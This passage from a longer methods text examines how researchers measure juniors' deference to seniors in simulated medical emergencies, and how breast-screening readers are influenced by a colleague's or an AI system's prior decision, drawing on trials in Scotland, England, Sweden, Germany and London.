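5. Assign participants at random to versions of the scene that differ in one respect, such as the senior's manner.
6. Film everything, and have at least two raters score the films without knowing which group each participant belonged to.
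7. Record whether the participant carried out the order, then reveal the deception in a debriefing.

Raters can be only partly blinded, because anyone who sees the surgeon being rude knows which version of the scene it is. Raters could work from a transcript of the participant's words alone, but they would lose tone and gesture.

The acting takes a good deal of preparation. Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, had students assist a senior doctor who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. To play the doctor, the researchers chose actors who looked authoritative, all white men between 40 and 60. Each practised on a mannequin beforehand and wore an earpiece through which an instructor told him when to deliver a key line. In some early sessions, the actors still handled the equipment so badly that students pointed it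 out, which gave those students an extra mistake to object to. A later trial, *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up*, rated its actors for consistency and dropped two participants because an actor had not followed the script.

### Scoring the objection

Most of these studies use the *modified Advocacy-Inquiry Score*, which rates challenges from 1 to 6 and is named after a two-sentence way of disagreeing. According to *How to disagree better*, the advocacy sentence points out a discrepancy, often beginning with "I noticed", and the inquiry asks an open question about the colleague's reasoning. The illustrative utterances below are for a case in which an anaesthetist keeps trying to insert a breathing tube while the patient's oxygen falls. The junior thinks the anaesthetist should stop and "bag" the patient, which means pushing oxygen into the lungs with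 a mask and a hand-squeezed bag.

| Score | What the junior does | Sample utterance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says nothing | (Silence) |
| 2 | Makes an oblique remark | "Oxygen is at 88 per cent." |
| 3 | Asks about the plan or suggests a backup | "Shall I get the bag ready?" |
| 4 | Asks or argues repeatedly and opens a discussion | "It's still dropping. Don't you think we should come out and bag her?" |
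| 5 | States the concern crisply and asks for the reasoning | "I can see her oxygen is dangerously low. Why are we trying again?" |
| 6 | Takes over, stops the senior or calls for help | "Stop there. I'm bagging her, and I'm calling another consultant." |

The steps are not equal in size, so researchers usually report medians. They also have to choose between reporting a participant's best score and the total over all the chances to object. The total can mislead, because a junior who hints four times scores 8 points, while one who stops the senior at the first chance, and so ends the scene, scores 6.

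A junior's words and actions can also differ. The British doctor who objected to injecting vincristine would have earned some credit on this scale for objecting, but he then injected it and the patient died. A study therefore also needs a precisely defined behavioural endpoint. One of Sydor's residents had connected the bag of blood and hung it up, but later maintained that he hadn't really given it because someone else had made the decision.

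Raters need the same checks as observers in a real operating room. Violato and colleagues asked two raters whether each student had directly challenged the doctor. The raters agreed on 51 of 59 students, with a kappa of 0.67, and resolved the other eight through discussion. The coding should be judged by that initial kappa, because raters can reach full agreement through discussion even when their separate judgments are unreliable.

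### A friendly team and a forbidden transfusion

Sydor and colleagues tested whether a flatter hierarchy would make residents more willing to refuse to give the blood. They randomly assigned each resident to one of two operating-room teams played by actors. Wong (2015), in *Using qualitative and mixed methodologies to explore hierarchy in the operating room*, describes the steep team as formal and impersonal and the flat one as informal and friendly. The blood was given by 62 per cent of residents in the steep team and 57 per cent in the flat team. Neither this difference nor the difference in challenge scores was significant.

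The study was too small to rule out an effect of hierarchy. With about 25 residents in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the five-point gap runs from roughly 23 points in favour of the steep team to 33 points in favour of the flat one. Still, a pleasant atmosphere was not enough to make most residents refuse.

Experience mattered more. Final-year residents typically made effective challenges, while second-years asked a single question or made one remark and did not press further. Beament and Mercer (2016), in *Speak up! Barriers to challenging erroneous decisions of seniors in anaesthesia*, found a similar pattern among British trainees, who did better overall. Juniors in their first two years of anaesthesia challenged a scripted error effectively, and those with the extra year of experience did so faster.

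*Power and conflict* (2015) varied the consultant's manner and came closer to finding an effect. In a simulated airway emergency, 34 trainees worked with a confederate playing a consultant who was either strict and exclusive or open and inclusive. They had four chances to challenge clearly wrong decisions. The median best score for these challenges was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one (p = 0.06). Even with the open consultant, the typical trainee did little more than ask about the plan.

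### Why a surgeon's instructions changed behaviour

Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*, found a much larger effect. They taught 55 medical students to burn tissue before cutting it, then had each assist at a simulated keyhole operation. The surgeon told some students "Your opinion is important" and others "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later he told every student to cut without burning. Students counted as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut. Of the 28 encouraged students, 23 spoke up (82 per cent), compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged students (30 per cent).

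That is a gap of 52 points, compared with 5 points for Sydor's friendly team. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference between two experiments of this size, so the cause is probably what the researchers manipulated.

The surgeon's script dealt directly with speaking up. A student told to "save questions for next time" knows that questions are unwelcome, while one told that their opinion is important has permission to ask. A friendly team gives residents no such information, because an attending can chat pleasantly and still write a damning assessment. When Sydor's team interviewed 44 of the residents after the scenario, they all described operating rooms as steeply hierarchical. They had formed that view over years of training, and a few minutes of friendly acting may not have changed it. If it didn't, they had no reason to behave differently.

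The students' task was also simpler. They had practised "burn, then cut" shortly before, and the surgeon's order broke that rule. The residents faced a dying patient and may have felt torn between respecting the patient's refusal and saving a life, a conflict that has little to do with rank.

Barzallo Salazar's trial had no neutral surgeon, so nobody can tell whether encouragement raised the rate of speaking up or discouragement lowered it. If discouragement caused most of the difference, the remedy for a hospital is to stop the few surgeons who silence people, and asking all the others to give an encouraging speech would achieve little.

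Changing who the senior is can also shift behaviour when the rank and the errors stay the same. In *Gender, power and leadership*, Pattni, Bould and colleagues (2017) had 29 respiratory therapists, who manage patients' breathing, assist either a male or a female anaesthetist in an airway emergency. The median score for a therapist's best challenge was 4 with the woman and 3 with the man. The median total score was 11 with the woman and 4 with the man, so the therapists also challenged her more often. With so few participants and actors, some of the effect could come from individual performances. A replication would need several men and several women to play the anaesthetist.

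Challenging the female anaesthetist's wrong decisions more often could benefit her patients, but the therapists might also have contested her correct decisions more often, which would slow down good care. The experiment can't show whether they did, because all the decisions it tested were wrong. A participant who objected to everything would get the highest score in any of these studies, even though deferring to a more accurate senior is often the right choice. To find out whether juniors can tell a senior's good orders from bad ones, researchers need to include some orders that look odd but are correct.

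### A relative at the bedside

Violato and colleagues set out to measure obedience in people who are neither doctors nor nurses. They tested 59 students, 40 in respiratory therapy and 19 in advanced paramedicine. The actor playing the doctor brushed off questions and offers of help and said, "It's ultimately my responsibility for what happens here," adding that he had to get the tube in. The researchers counted only direct challenges, roughly the top two levels of their challenge score, and found that 38 students challenged the doctor and 21 did not.

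For half of the students, another actor played a distraught relative of the patient. The researchers expected her presence to overload the students and make them more obedient, but the respiratory therapy students challenged the doctor more often when she was there (17 of 20) than when she was not (6 of 20).

The relative was meant to add to students' mental load, but she also changed the social situation. She questioned the doctor, voiced alarm about the patient and asked students whether they knew what to do. A student may have found it easier to object when she was already objecting, or harder to stay passive in front of her.

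The effect of the doctor's line about responsibility is also hard to assess. All 21 students who failed to challenge him heard it, but so did 28 who challenged him afterwards, one of whom replied that everyone was responsible for the patient. The remaining ten challenged him before he could say it, so the students who heard the line were already slower to challenge him. Measuring its effect would require randomly assigning some students never to hear it.

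### How soon nurses speak

Researchers can also observe the effects of rank in a simulation without planting a wrong order. For *Nurses' voice*, Krenz, Burtscher and colleagues (2020) filmed 39 teams of nurses, residents and consultants during emergency training in Zurich. The teams grew as members called for help, so the researchers divided each scene into phases and gave each phase a hierarchy score, to which a nurse added 0, a resident 1 and a consultant 2. They then counted how often nurses offered a suggestion, opinion or doubt, and recorded when the first one came.

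Hierarchy had no significant effect on how often nurses spoke, but it did affect how soon they spoke. Each extra point on the hierarchy score was associated with a delay of about 30 seconds, so a consultant's arrival would add about a minute. In Violato's scenario, where the typical scene lasted around a minute and a half, that would have used up most of the time available.

The estimate has two weaknesses. In 28 of the 81 phases no nurse spoke, and the researchers entered the length of the phase as the time to speak. A nurse who stayed silent through a two-minute phase is therefore recorded as faster than one who spoke after three minutes. Survival analysis, a method for timing events that may never happen, would count the silent nurse only as not having spoken within two minutes. Consultants also arrived when the patient was getting worse, rather than at random times, and nurses may have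 been busier then.

### When a hint is the challenge

A remark about the patient's oxygen ranks near the bottom of the challenge score. Taylor, Columbus and colleagues (2024) argue in *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* that researchers undervalue such remarks. They simulated an obstetric emergency 13 times with 39 staff. In each session, a consultant obstetrician secretly followed a script with five lapses, including asking for an unsuitable drug and delaying when colleagues called for help.

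The staff rarely challenged the senior directly, but they hinted often. In interviews, they described stating a fact and leaving the senior to draw the conclusion, asking a question "for my own learning", or admitting that they felt uncomfortable with a procedure. A nurse might also prepare the equipment for a caesarean that nobody had ordered.

Their main reason was that the patient, a woman in labour, could hear an argument, unlike the anaesthetised patients in most earlier simulations. The staff thought that open disagreement would frighten her and damage her trust in the team. The consultants came to share this view and said they preferred hints, at least in front of patients. Some staff could imagine making a direct challenge only if the patient was about to die.

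In Violato's study, the students who never challenged the doctor directly offered an average of four suggestions or questions and read out the oxygen level five times. They made about as many remarks per minute as the students who did challenge him, which is a good reason not to attribute every low score to a lack of courage.

But the obstetric study also gives reason not to rely on hints. The consultants were at first surprised and unsettled that nobody had challenged them. They recognised many of the hints only in the debriefing, even though they knew which mistakes they were making. A consultant who believed in the plan would have had even less reason to notice. The case of Elaine Bromiley, which Pattni, Arzola and colleagues retell in their review, shows how badly this can end. Two anaesthetists and a surgeon repeatedly failed to secure her airway during a routine procedure. Nurses realised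 that she needed a surgical opening in the windpipe and brought the equipment into the room, but the doctors carried on and she died.

A simulation with a scripted senior can't show whether hints work, because that depends on how real seniors respond. Researchers could reverse the design by giving an unsuspecting consultant misleading information, so that the mistake is honest, and having a confederate junior either hint or object plainly. They would then measure whether, and how quickly, the consultant changed course.

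### Reasons for silence

Interviews after the scene help to separate informational from normative influence. In *Facing hierarchy* (Garber, Posner and colleagues, 2022), eight obstetric residents asked for an urgent caesarean, and the attending refused. Some residents thought they might be wrong because they were still learning, which is informational influence. One worried that making trouble would hurt their chances of getting a job, which is normative influence.

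Others left the decision to the attending. They felt they had done their duty by reporting the baby's heart rate, because the attending was now responsible. This resembles both kinds of influence but can happen without either. A resident can be certain that the attending is wrong, have no fear of an argument, and still believe that the decision belongs to the attending.

A more senior resident whom the participants knew played the attending in that study. They still felt the hierarchy, which suggests that a convincing role matters more than having a stranger play it. One participant found the absence of a charge nurse, the nurse who runs the ward, unrealistic because in real life the resident would have brought her in. A scene with only one junior and one senior removes that option, so it may make juniors look more helpless than they are.

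Some participants stay silent because they haven't seen the mistake. In the second scenario of *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up*, the doctor dropped an arterial line, a thin tube that goes into an artery, into a bin, then took it out and kept using it. Only 15 of the 34 students noticed. Several seemed to be looking straight at him but couldn't remember it in the debriefing, although almost all of them knew the rule he had broken. Such a student would get a challenge score of 1, the same as a student who saw everything and was too afraid to speak. Researchers can avoid this confusion by asking participants what they noticed before telling them what the scene was about.

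### Small groups and suspicious participants

These experiments are expensive to stage, and most have between 15 and 30 people in each group. With 25 in each, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is close to 40 percentage points. The effect Barzallo Salazar found was that large. A study of this size would almost certainly miss a smaller but still worthwhile effect, such as a change in the senior's manner that persuaded one more junior in ten to refuse a dangerous order.

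Results also vary between places, so a study at a single site may not represent students elsewhere. In the first scenario of the arterial line trial, 19 of 20 respiratory therapy students at one Alberta college successfully challenged an anaesthetist, compared with 18 of 30 at another. The researchers learned afterwards that an instructor at the first college had been encouraging students to speak up since the start of their course.

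People in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and some will guess what. Violato and colleagues told students that the study was about personality and learning. Before the scene, the researchers showed the students a list of names that included Stanley Milgram, known for his experiments on obedience, and afterwards they asked whether anyone had been suspicious. Two students recognised Milgram's name but stayed in the analysis. The researchers excluded a third, who had a psychology degree and had guessed the study's purpose.

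The checks could not remove a more ordinary clue, which was that the same students had practised speaking up in class about two weeks earlier. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and colleagues, 2017) found that specific training improves how residents challenge a supervisor in a simulated emergency, so the practice may have raised the number of challenges. The facilitators could also let a scene run past its two-minute limit if a student seemed about to object, which would raise the number further.

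It is unclear how much the deception adds. The later Alberta trial told students that it was about speaking up, and 60 per cent of those at Violato's college successfully challenged the doctor. In the earlier, deceptive study, 58 per cent of the respiratory therapy students did so, but the figure was only 30 per cent among those who faced the doctor without the relative. The later trial also required three separate challenges instead of one. The studies differ too much for these figures to settle the question, but a direct comparison would be easy to run.

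### Deceiving colleagues

A participant who doesn't know the purpose of a study can't fully consent to it. Researchers therefore explain the deception as soon as the scene ends. Violato's team also asked students about any discomfort and checked that they still consented. The students left by a separate exit so that they couldn't warn those still waiting.

Besides correcting a false story, the debriefing has to help a resident who has just learned that they would give blood to a patient who had refused it, and that their teachers filmed them doing it. Sydor's team used the session to teach ways of challenging a senior. An interviewer with no authority over the residents then spoke to them privately, with a plan for stopping if anyone became distressed. The obstetricians in Taylor's study had misled people they work with every week, which makes a careful explanation even more important.

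Rank can influence whether people agree to join a study, as it can influence their decisions in a real operating room. The researchers told the students in Violato's study that refusing would not affect their grades, but the students heard about the study in class and took part during time set aside for simulation training.

### When the wrong order comes from a machine

Researchers have shown in a simulated intensive care unit that software can take the confederate's place, but the design has to change. A junior who ignores a recommendation on a screen doesn't embarrass anyone or risk a bad assessment from the software. The junior also has nobody to challenge, so the challenge score applies only to what they say to colleagues about the advice. The main endpoint becomes whether the junior accepts or overrides the advice. Researchers can also record what the junior checked before deciding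 and how long the decision took.

To compare a senior with a machine fairly, researchers need both to make the same mistake at the same moment and give the same explanation. Participants also need to believe that the two are equally accurate. Pressure is harder to match, because a confederate playing the senior who repeats an order three times applies more of it than a single message on a screen. Researchers must either repeat the message or limit the senior to one sentence.

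In hospitals, residents will often get the same advice from the machine and a senior. An attending may read the machine's recommendation, agree with it and tell the resident to go ahead. The following hypothetical design separates the two influences. Residents must order a drug for which one dose is clearly dangerous.

| Group | Software recommends | Attending | Residents who order the dangerous dose |
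|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Leaves it to the resident | 5 of 100 |
| B | Dangerous dose | Leaves it to the resident | 25 of 100 |
| C | Nothing | Orders the dangerous dose | 50 of 100 |
| D | Dangerous dose | Orders it and cites the software | 70 of 100 |
| E | Safe dose | Orders the dangerous dose | 30 of 100 |

In these invented results, the software's mistake leads 20 more residents in 100 to order the dangerous dose, whether the attending stays out of the decision (B compared with A) or endorses the advice (D compared with C). If only 50 in 100 had ordered it in group D, as in group C, the software would have added nothing to the effect of the attending's authority. Asking residents confidentially which dose they believe is right would help show whether those in group D were persuaded or merely complied.

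Detecting a difference between 50 and 70 per cent with reasonable confidence takes about 90 people in each group, or 450 in all, which is more than seven times as many as Violato and colleagues tested. Researchers can collect more data from each participant with software, which can advise on twenty patients in an hour and be wrong about three of them. If a senior made three gross errors in an hour, participants would soon suspect that the senior was acting. However, a resident who catches the software's first mistake will probably trust it less for the rest of the session. Researchers should vary the order of the cases so that the mistakes don't always come at the same point.

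Group E differs from the experiments with a human confederate because the junior's support comes from software, which has no rank in the team. A resident who would never tell an attending "that dose is dangerous" might well say "the software is suggesting half of that". This remark rates low on the challenge score, and researchers should record whether the attending acts on it.

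## Measuring influence in double-read mammograms

Staging a senior's mistake takes an actor, a simulator and a debriefing for every participant. Breast screening services routinely collect comparable evidence. Two people judge the same X-rays, a computer stores what each decided and in what order, and a biopsy may later show who was right. These records cover far more decisions than any simulator study could, but researchers cannot control who reads with whom, and they rarely learn the reasons for a decision.

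### Two readers and a way to settle disagreements

In *double reading*, two readers assess the same mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Each decides whether to *recall* the woman for further tests or wait until her next routine screen. In Britain, readers include radiologists, other breast doctors and specially trained radiographers. Screening studies tend to record readers' years of experience rather than their hospital rank, so they measure deference to experience more directly than deference to rank.

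*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) describes different ways that services settle disagreements between readers. Under the "or" rule, the service recalls the woman if either reader wants to. In a consensus meeting, readers discuss the case until they agree. In arbitration, a third reader reviews the specific disagreement and decides. In pseudo-arbitration, the third reader gives an opinion without knowing what the dispute is about, and so can't simply side with the more senior colleague.

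A second reader is useful only if they sometimes see what the first one missed, so one who always copied the first would find no extra cancers. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that adding a second reader in the Dutch programme raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens and the recall rate from 3.0 to 3.6 per cent.

Those Dutch readers were *blinded*, meaning they could not see each other's decisions. In the English screening software, blinding replaces the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". Scotland uses optional unblinding, in which the second reader starts without the first opinion but can open it, and can also see whose it is. An inexperienced reader can therefore learn a respected colleague's decision before making their own.

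### The same two readers in both orders

de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, looked for signs of deference in the records of the service in north-east Scotland. They began with 98,829 routine appointments between August 2015 and March 2020. After they removed unusable examinations, women with reported symptoms, and readers and pairs with few readings, they had 83,265 examinations by 11 readers in 81 pairs. The readers had between 1 and 20 years of experience.

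Eleven people can form only 55 pairs, so the 81 pairs must include many of them twice, once in each order. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.581 across the 81 pairs and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96.

Agreement was higher when the first reader was more experienced (a correlation of 0.330) and lower when the second reader was more experienced (−0.235). Agreement correlated most strongly (−0.395) with the second reader's years of experience minus the first's. This difference accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in agreement between pairs.

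The opposite signs are more informative than the size. Agreement rose with the first reader's experience but fell with the second's. Deference explains this more easily than skill alone does, because only the second reader has an opinion to defer to. If experienced readers were simply better and nobody looked at anyone else's answer, two good readers would agree more often than two poor ones, and agreement would rise with the experience of either reader.

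Comparing the same two people in both orders is a stronger test, because it holds their skill and habits constant. In an invented example, an experienced reader, Ann, and a newcomer, Ben, read the same 1,000 mammograms. Working independently, each recalls 50 women, 25 of whom are the same, which gives a kappa of 0.47. If Ben reads second, sees Ann's decisions and adopts 10 recalls he would not have made alone, kappa rises to 0.62. If Ann reads second and ignores Ben's decisions, kappa is 0.47 again.

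de Vries and colleagues made this comparison for each reader across all the partners with whom the reader had worked in both orders. Agreement differed significantly by order for four of the ten readers they could test. If order made no difference, ten tests would produce a significant result about once in every two studies, so four is a lot. However, a strict correction for running ten tests would leave at most one of the four results significant.

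Even this comparison is observational, so the mammograms that Ann reads first may differ from those she reads second. For example, she may tend to read second on days when the service screens more women for the first time. These women have no earlier images, which makes their mammograms harder to judge. Assigning the reading order at random would solve this problem with almost no extra effort.

### What the Scottish records leave out

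The records do not show whether the second reader opened the first opinion. The correlations therefore mix cases where the reader looked with cases where they did not, and influence could be much stronger than the average when they looked. Logging each click would help, but readers probably look more often when they are unsure, so comparing opened and unopened opinions would partly mean comparing hard and easy mammograms.

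A second limitation is that the 81 pairs share 11 readers. An unusually agreeable reader affects every pair they belong to, so the pairs are not independent and the published p-values are probably too small. A plain correlation also gives the same weight to a pair with 118 examinations as to one with 4,573. A model with a separate term for each reader in each role would deal with both problems.

How the service pairs readers could also matter. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a later study in the same region, describes routinely pairing inexperienced readers with experienced ones. If the service already did this before 2020, its records would contain few pairs of inexperienced readers, and it would be hard to tell how much such readers copy each other.

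Pairs that agreed more often did not find significantly more or fewer cancers, so their agreement did not seem to harm patients. They also sent fewer cases to arbitration. A pair with a kappa of 0.8 sent 36 fewer per 1,000 than one with a kappa of 0.4.

But the study could easily have missed harm to patients. The service found 712 cancers, an average of only about nine per pair, and detection rates for individual pairs ranged from zero to 31 per 1,000. The data also leave out *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings. If a junior reader dismisses a suspicious shadow because a senior colleague saw nothing, a cancer missed this way may well become an interval cancer.

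### Hiding the first opinion

Blinding provides a more direct test, because a second reader who can't see the first opinion can't defer to it. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. The software recorded whether blinding was on when each reader saved a decision. Blinding was on for the second reader in 34 per cent of cases.

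When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader disagreed 38.6 per cent of the time with blinding and 33.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between readers and centres, the gap was about five percentage points for women at their first screen. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, blinding made practically no difference. The second reader recalled about 2.3 per cent of these women at a first screen either way.

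So the English second readers seem to have followed the first reader's decisions to recall but not the decisions against recall, possibly because a recall points to something specific and a second reader who dismisses it risks missing a cancer. Agreement also settles the decision at centres that arbitrate only disagreements. The unblinded group contained 39,407 women whom the first reader had recalled. If influence explains the whole 5.6-percentage-point gap, it prevented disagreements that would normally have sent about 2,200 of these women to arbitration.

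Most centres used either blinding or open reading almost throughout, so differences between centres could be mistaken for effects of blinding. Cooper and colleagues could check for this in the first readers, who decide before the second reader and so cannot be influenced by the second reader's decision. Second readers recalled 4.73 per cent of women where they were blinded and 5.18 per cent where they were not. First readers also recalled fewer women where second readers were blinded (5.09 against 5.35 per cent), so part of the second readers' gap must have had a cause other than seeing the first reader's decision. Some first readers may have acted differently because they knew that a colleague would see their decision.

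This weakens the case that blinding improved the results for patients. After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96 per cent of women with blinding and 4.16 per cent without it. Of the women recalled, 22.1 per cent had cancer with blinding and 20.6 per cent without it. Some centres may have been more reluctant to recall women in general, which could account for some of these differences. That is a less convincing explanation for the copied recalls, because the same reluctance should also have shown up when the first reader had not recalled the woman, and it did not.

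A 2015 Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, summarised by Cooper and colleagues, compared blinded with non-blinded reading in a system that recalled every woman whose readers disagreed.

| Dutch comparison | Blinded | Not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 83.1% | 75.5% |
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 2.6% | 2.2% |
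| Interval cancers per 1,000 screens | 1.5 | 2.1 |

Under the "or" rule, copying a recall changes nothing, because the first reader's decision is enough to recall the woman. Only copying a reassurance can lower the recall rate. The Dutch figures therefore suggest that second readers held back suspicions when they could see that the first reader had none. Cooper and colleagues did not find this kind of influence. Perhaps the Dutch readers were more hesitant because no arbiter would check a recall they added. The countries also differ in other ways, and two studies can't show which difference matters.

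The Dutch team later had randomly assigned third readers settle the old disagreements to estimate the effect of arbitration. With arbitration, blinding no longer raised the recall rate (2.2 against 2.3 per cent) but was still associated with a higher cancer detection rate (6.8 against 6.3 per 1,000). The effect of influence on patients therefore depends on how the service handles disagreements, so a figure from one system can't be assumed to apply to another.

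### When only the machine sees something

Image-reading software can also act as a reader, flagging any examination that scores above its threshold. The records then show how a group of radiologists treats flags from a machine and flags from a colleague.

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial recorded this for 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI system read every examination independently, and a flag from any of them sent it to a consensus discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (*Radiology*, March 2025), counts what happened to the flagged examinations. The last column of this table is calculated from the paper's figures.

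| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 | 5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 | 97 |
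| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 | 283 |

After the consensus discussion, women flagged by only one radiologist were three times as likely to be recalled as women flagged only by the AI, yet twice as many cancers were found in the AI-only group. The contrast was similar when two of the three readers agreed. The service recalled 40 women for each cancer it found when both radiologists had flagged the examination and the AI had not, compared with four when the AI and one radiologist had flagged it.

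According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers wrote that the results suggest "a differential reliance on decision support" from AI and from a fellow radiologist. They warned that this difference could hide some of the benefit of AI in screening.

A newer study shows a weaker form of the same pattern. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women at six sites in one German screening unit. The two radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, but everyone could see it in the consensus meeting. Double reading found 105 cancers, and the AI found ten more.

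The published totals for different combinations of readers can be used to work out what happened to examinations that only people or only software flagged. The Swedish row for radiologists combines examinations that one radiologist flagged with those that both flagged, so that the two countries can be compared.

| | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
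| Sweden, radiologists only | 2,487 | 623 (25%) | 18 | 2.9 |
| Sweden, AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| Germany, radiologists only | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 | 3.1 |
| Germany, AI only | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 6.7 |

In both countries, the meeting recalled a much smaller share of the women whom only the AI had flagged. The German difference in cancers per recall is based on only 23 cancers and could be due to chance. The German study also used a different AI system, with its own threshold, so the two sets of figures don't show that German radiologists trusted AI more than Swedish ones did.

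### Does the meeting demand more from the machine?

In Sweden, the meeting recalled a smaller share of the women flagged by a machine than of those flagged by a human reader, and a larger share of those it recalled had cancer. The meeting may need stronger evidence to recall a woman when the flag comes from a machine. Suppose the members act as if they estimate each woman's chance of cancer and recall her if it exceeds some threshold. Setting a higher threshold for machine flags would produce both results.

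But the same figures can arise from a single threshold. The number of cancers per recall is an average over everyone the meeting recalled, whereas the threshold concerns the least suspicious woman it would still recall. A group with a few obvious cancers will have a high average wherever the threshold is. Here are two invented versions of the 1,886 examinations that only the AI flagged:

| | Same threshold as for radiologists (2%) | Stricter threshold for AI (10%) |
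|---|---|---|
| Women the meeting recalls | 36 with a 50% chance of cancer and 50 with a 2% chance | 86 with a 22% chance |
| Women it does not recall | 1,800 with a 0.1% chance | 200 with a 5% chance and 1,600 with a 0.1% chance |
| Cancers found | 19 | 19 |
| Cancers missed | about 2 | about 12 |

Both versions produce 86 recalls and 19 cancers, as in the trial, and differ only in the women whom the meeting decided not to recall. To find out whether the meeting overruled the machine too often, researchers have to follow those women and count the cancers that appear later. AuntMinnie reported that the Swedish team planned such an analysis of interval cancers once enough time had passed.

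A low yield sets a tighter upper limit on the threshold than a high one does. Among the recalled women whom both radiologists, but not the AI, had flagged, 2.5 per cent had cancer, so the meeting must have been willing to recall at least some women with a chance of 2.5 per cent or less. The 22 per cent yield from the AI's flags shows only that the threshold for those women was no higher than 22 per cent, and it could have been far lower.

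The researchers offered the rival explanation that AI may flag mammograms whose signs of cancer are "less obvious for a radiologist". In that case the members of the meeting would see nothing suspicious in the marked area and decline to recall the woman, whether AI or a colleague had marked it.

In the German study, the two readers attended the consensus meeting with a programme director. A radiologist who had flagged an examination could explain why, and colleagues who disagreed would have to say so in person. The software could only display a mark and a score. A higher recall rate for radiologists' flags may therefore also reflect better explanations, or reluctance to contradict a colleague who is present. Such reluctance would be normative influence, but the published counts can't separate it from the effect of better explanations.

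The kind of cancer matters too. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found in the German study belonged to a type that usually grows slowly, and some of them might never have caused harm. The 13 cancers that the AI missed included four of an aggressive type. Clinicians at a meeting who knew this might reasonably ask for more evidence before acting on the AI's flag alone. But cancers that only the AI finds are not always harmless. One of the Swedish women whom only the AI had flagged had a 9-millimetre invasive tumour that had spread to a lymph node.

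### Following the women who were not recalled

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms from two London screening centres. Later records showed who had developed cancer over the next 39 months, so they could count cancers in women whom arbiters did not recall. In one version of the workflow, Google's AI replaced the second reader. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases as they would in practice, but their decisions did not affect the women's care.

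The arbiters overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or later developed it. They also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer. So about 4 per cent of the AI recalls they rejected were of women diagnosed with cancer during those 39 months.

Four per cent is higher than the yield from the Swedish recalls based on radiologists' flags alone, but it would be unfair to conclude that the London arbiters were too strict. Only 13 of the 93 cancers were found at the original screen. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening round, up to three years later. Some may have been invisible or not yet present at the original screen.

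The AI had also often been right that a woman had cancer but marked the wrong place on her mammogram. It did this in 36 of the 84 cases in which experts had recorded the cancer's location. An arbiter who looked there and saw healthy tissue had little reason to recall the woman. The most troubling rejections are the 24 cases in which the AI had marked only the cancer. In another 20, it had marked the cancer along with other areas that might have distracted the arbiters. The remaining four women each had more than one cancer, and the AI had found only one.

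The arbiters also had earlier mammograms for 75 per cent of the 93 women, compared with 51 per cent of all the cases that went to arbitration in the AI workflow. The AI did not analyse earlier images. A shadow that has looked the same for six years is less worrying than a new one, so the arbiters had a sensible reason to overrule the software, even though it turned out to be right in these cases.

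Some of those rejected flags were for women who were later diagnosed with cancer. Before arbitration, either the AI or the first reader had flagged 32 per cent of the women who went on to have an interval cancer. Arbitration reduced this to 9 per cent. With two human readers, the figure fell from 15 to 6 per cent. Arbitration therefore left the AI workflow with little of its advantage in finding cancers early. On the study's main measures, the AI workflow was no worse than the usual one.

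The study did not test whether the arbiters would have treated a colleague's flag the same way. They could tell the AI's opinion from the human reader's because the AI's marks appeared on the images and the reader's opinion was on paper. Of the 21 arbiters who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options.

### A record of the first view

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied software with a "safety net" in German breast screening. The radiologist first reads the mammogram without the alert. If the radiologist calls it normal and the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert marks the area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. Each alert therefore leaves a record of the radiologist's first view, which routine records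 usually lack, along with the AI's conflicting advice and the final decision.

The software displayed 2,233 of these alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077, or 48 per cent. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is more than one cancer for every three recalls, an even higher yield than from the AI's flags in Sweden. Some of these women might have been diagnosed anyway, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram. The paper does not give the number of cancers among the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected, so readers cannot tell whether 48 per cent was too low.

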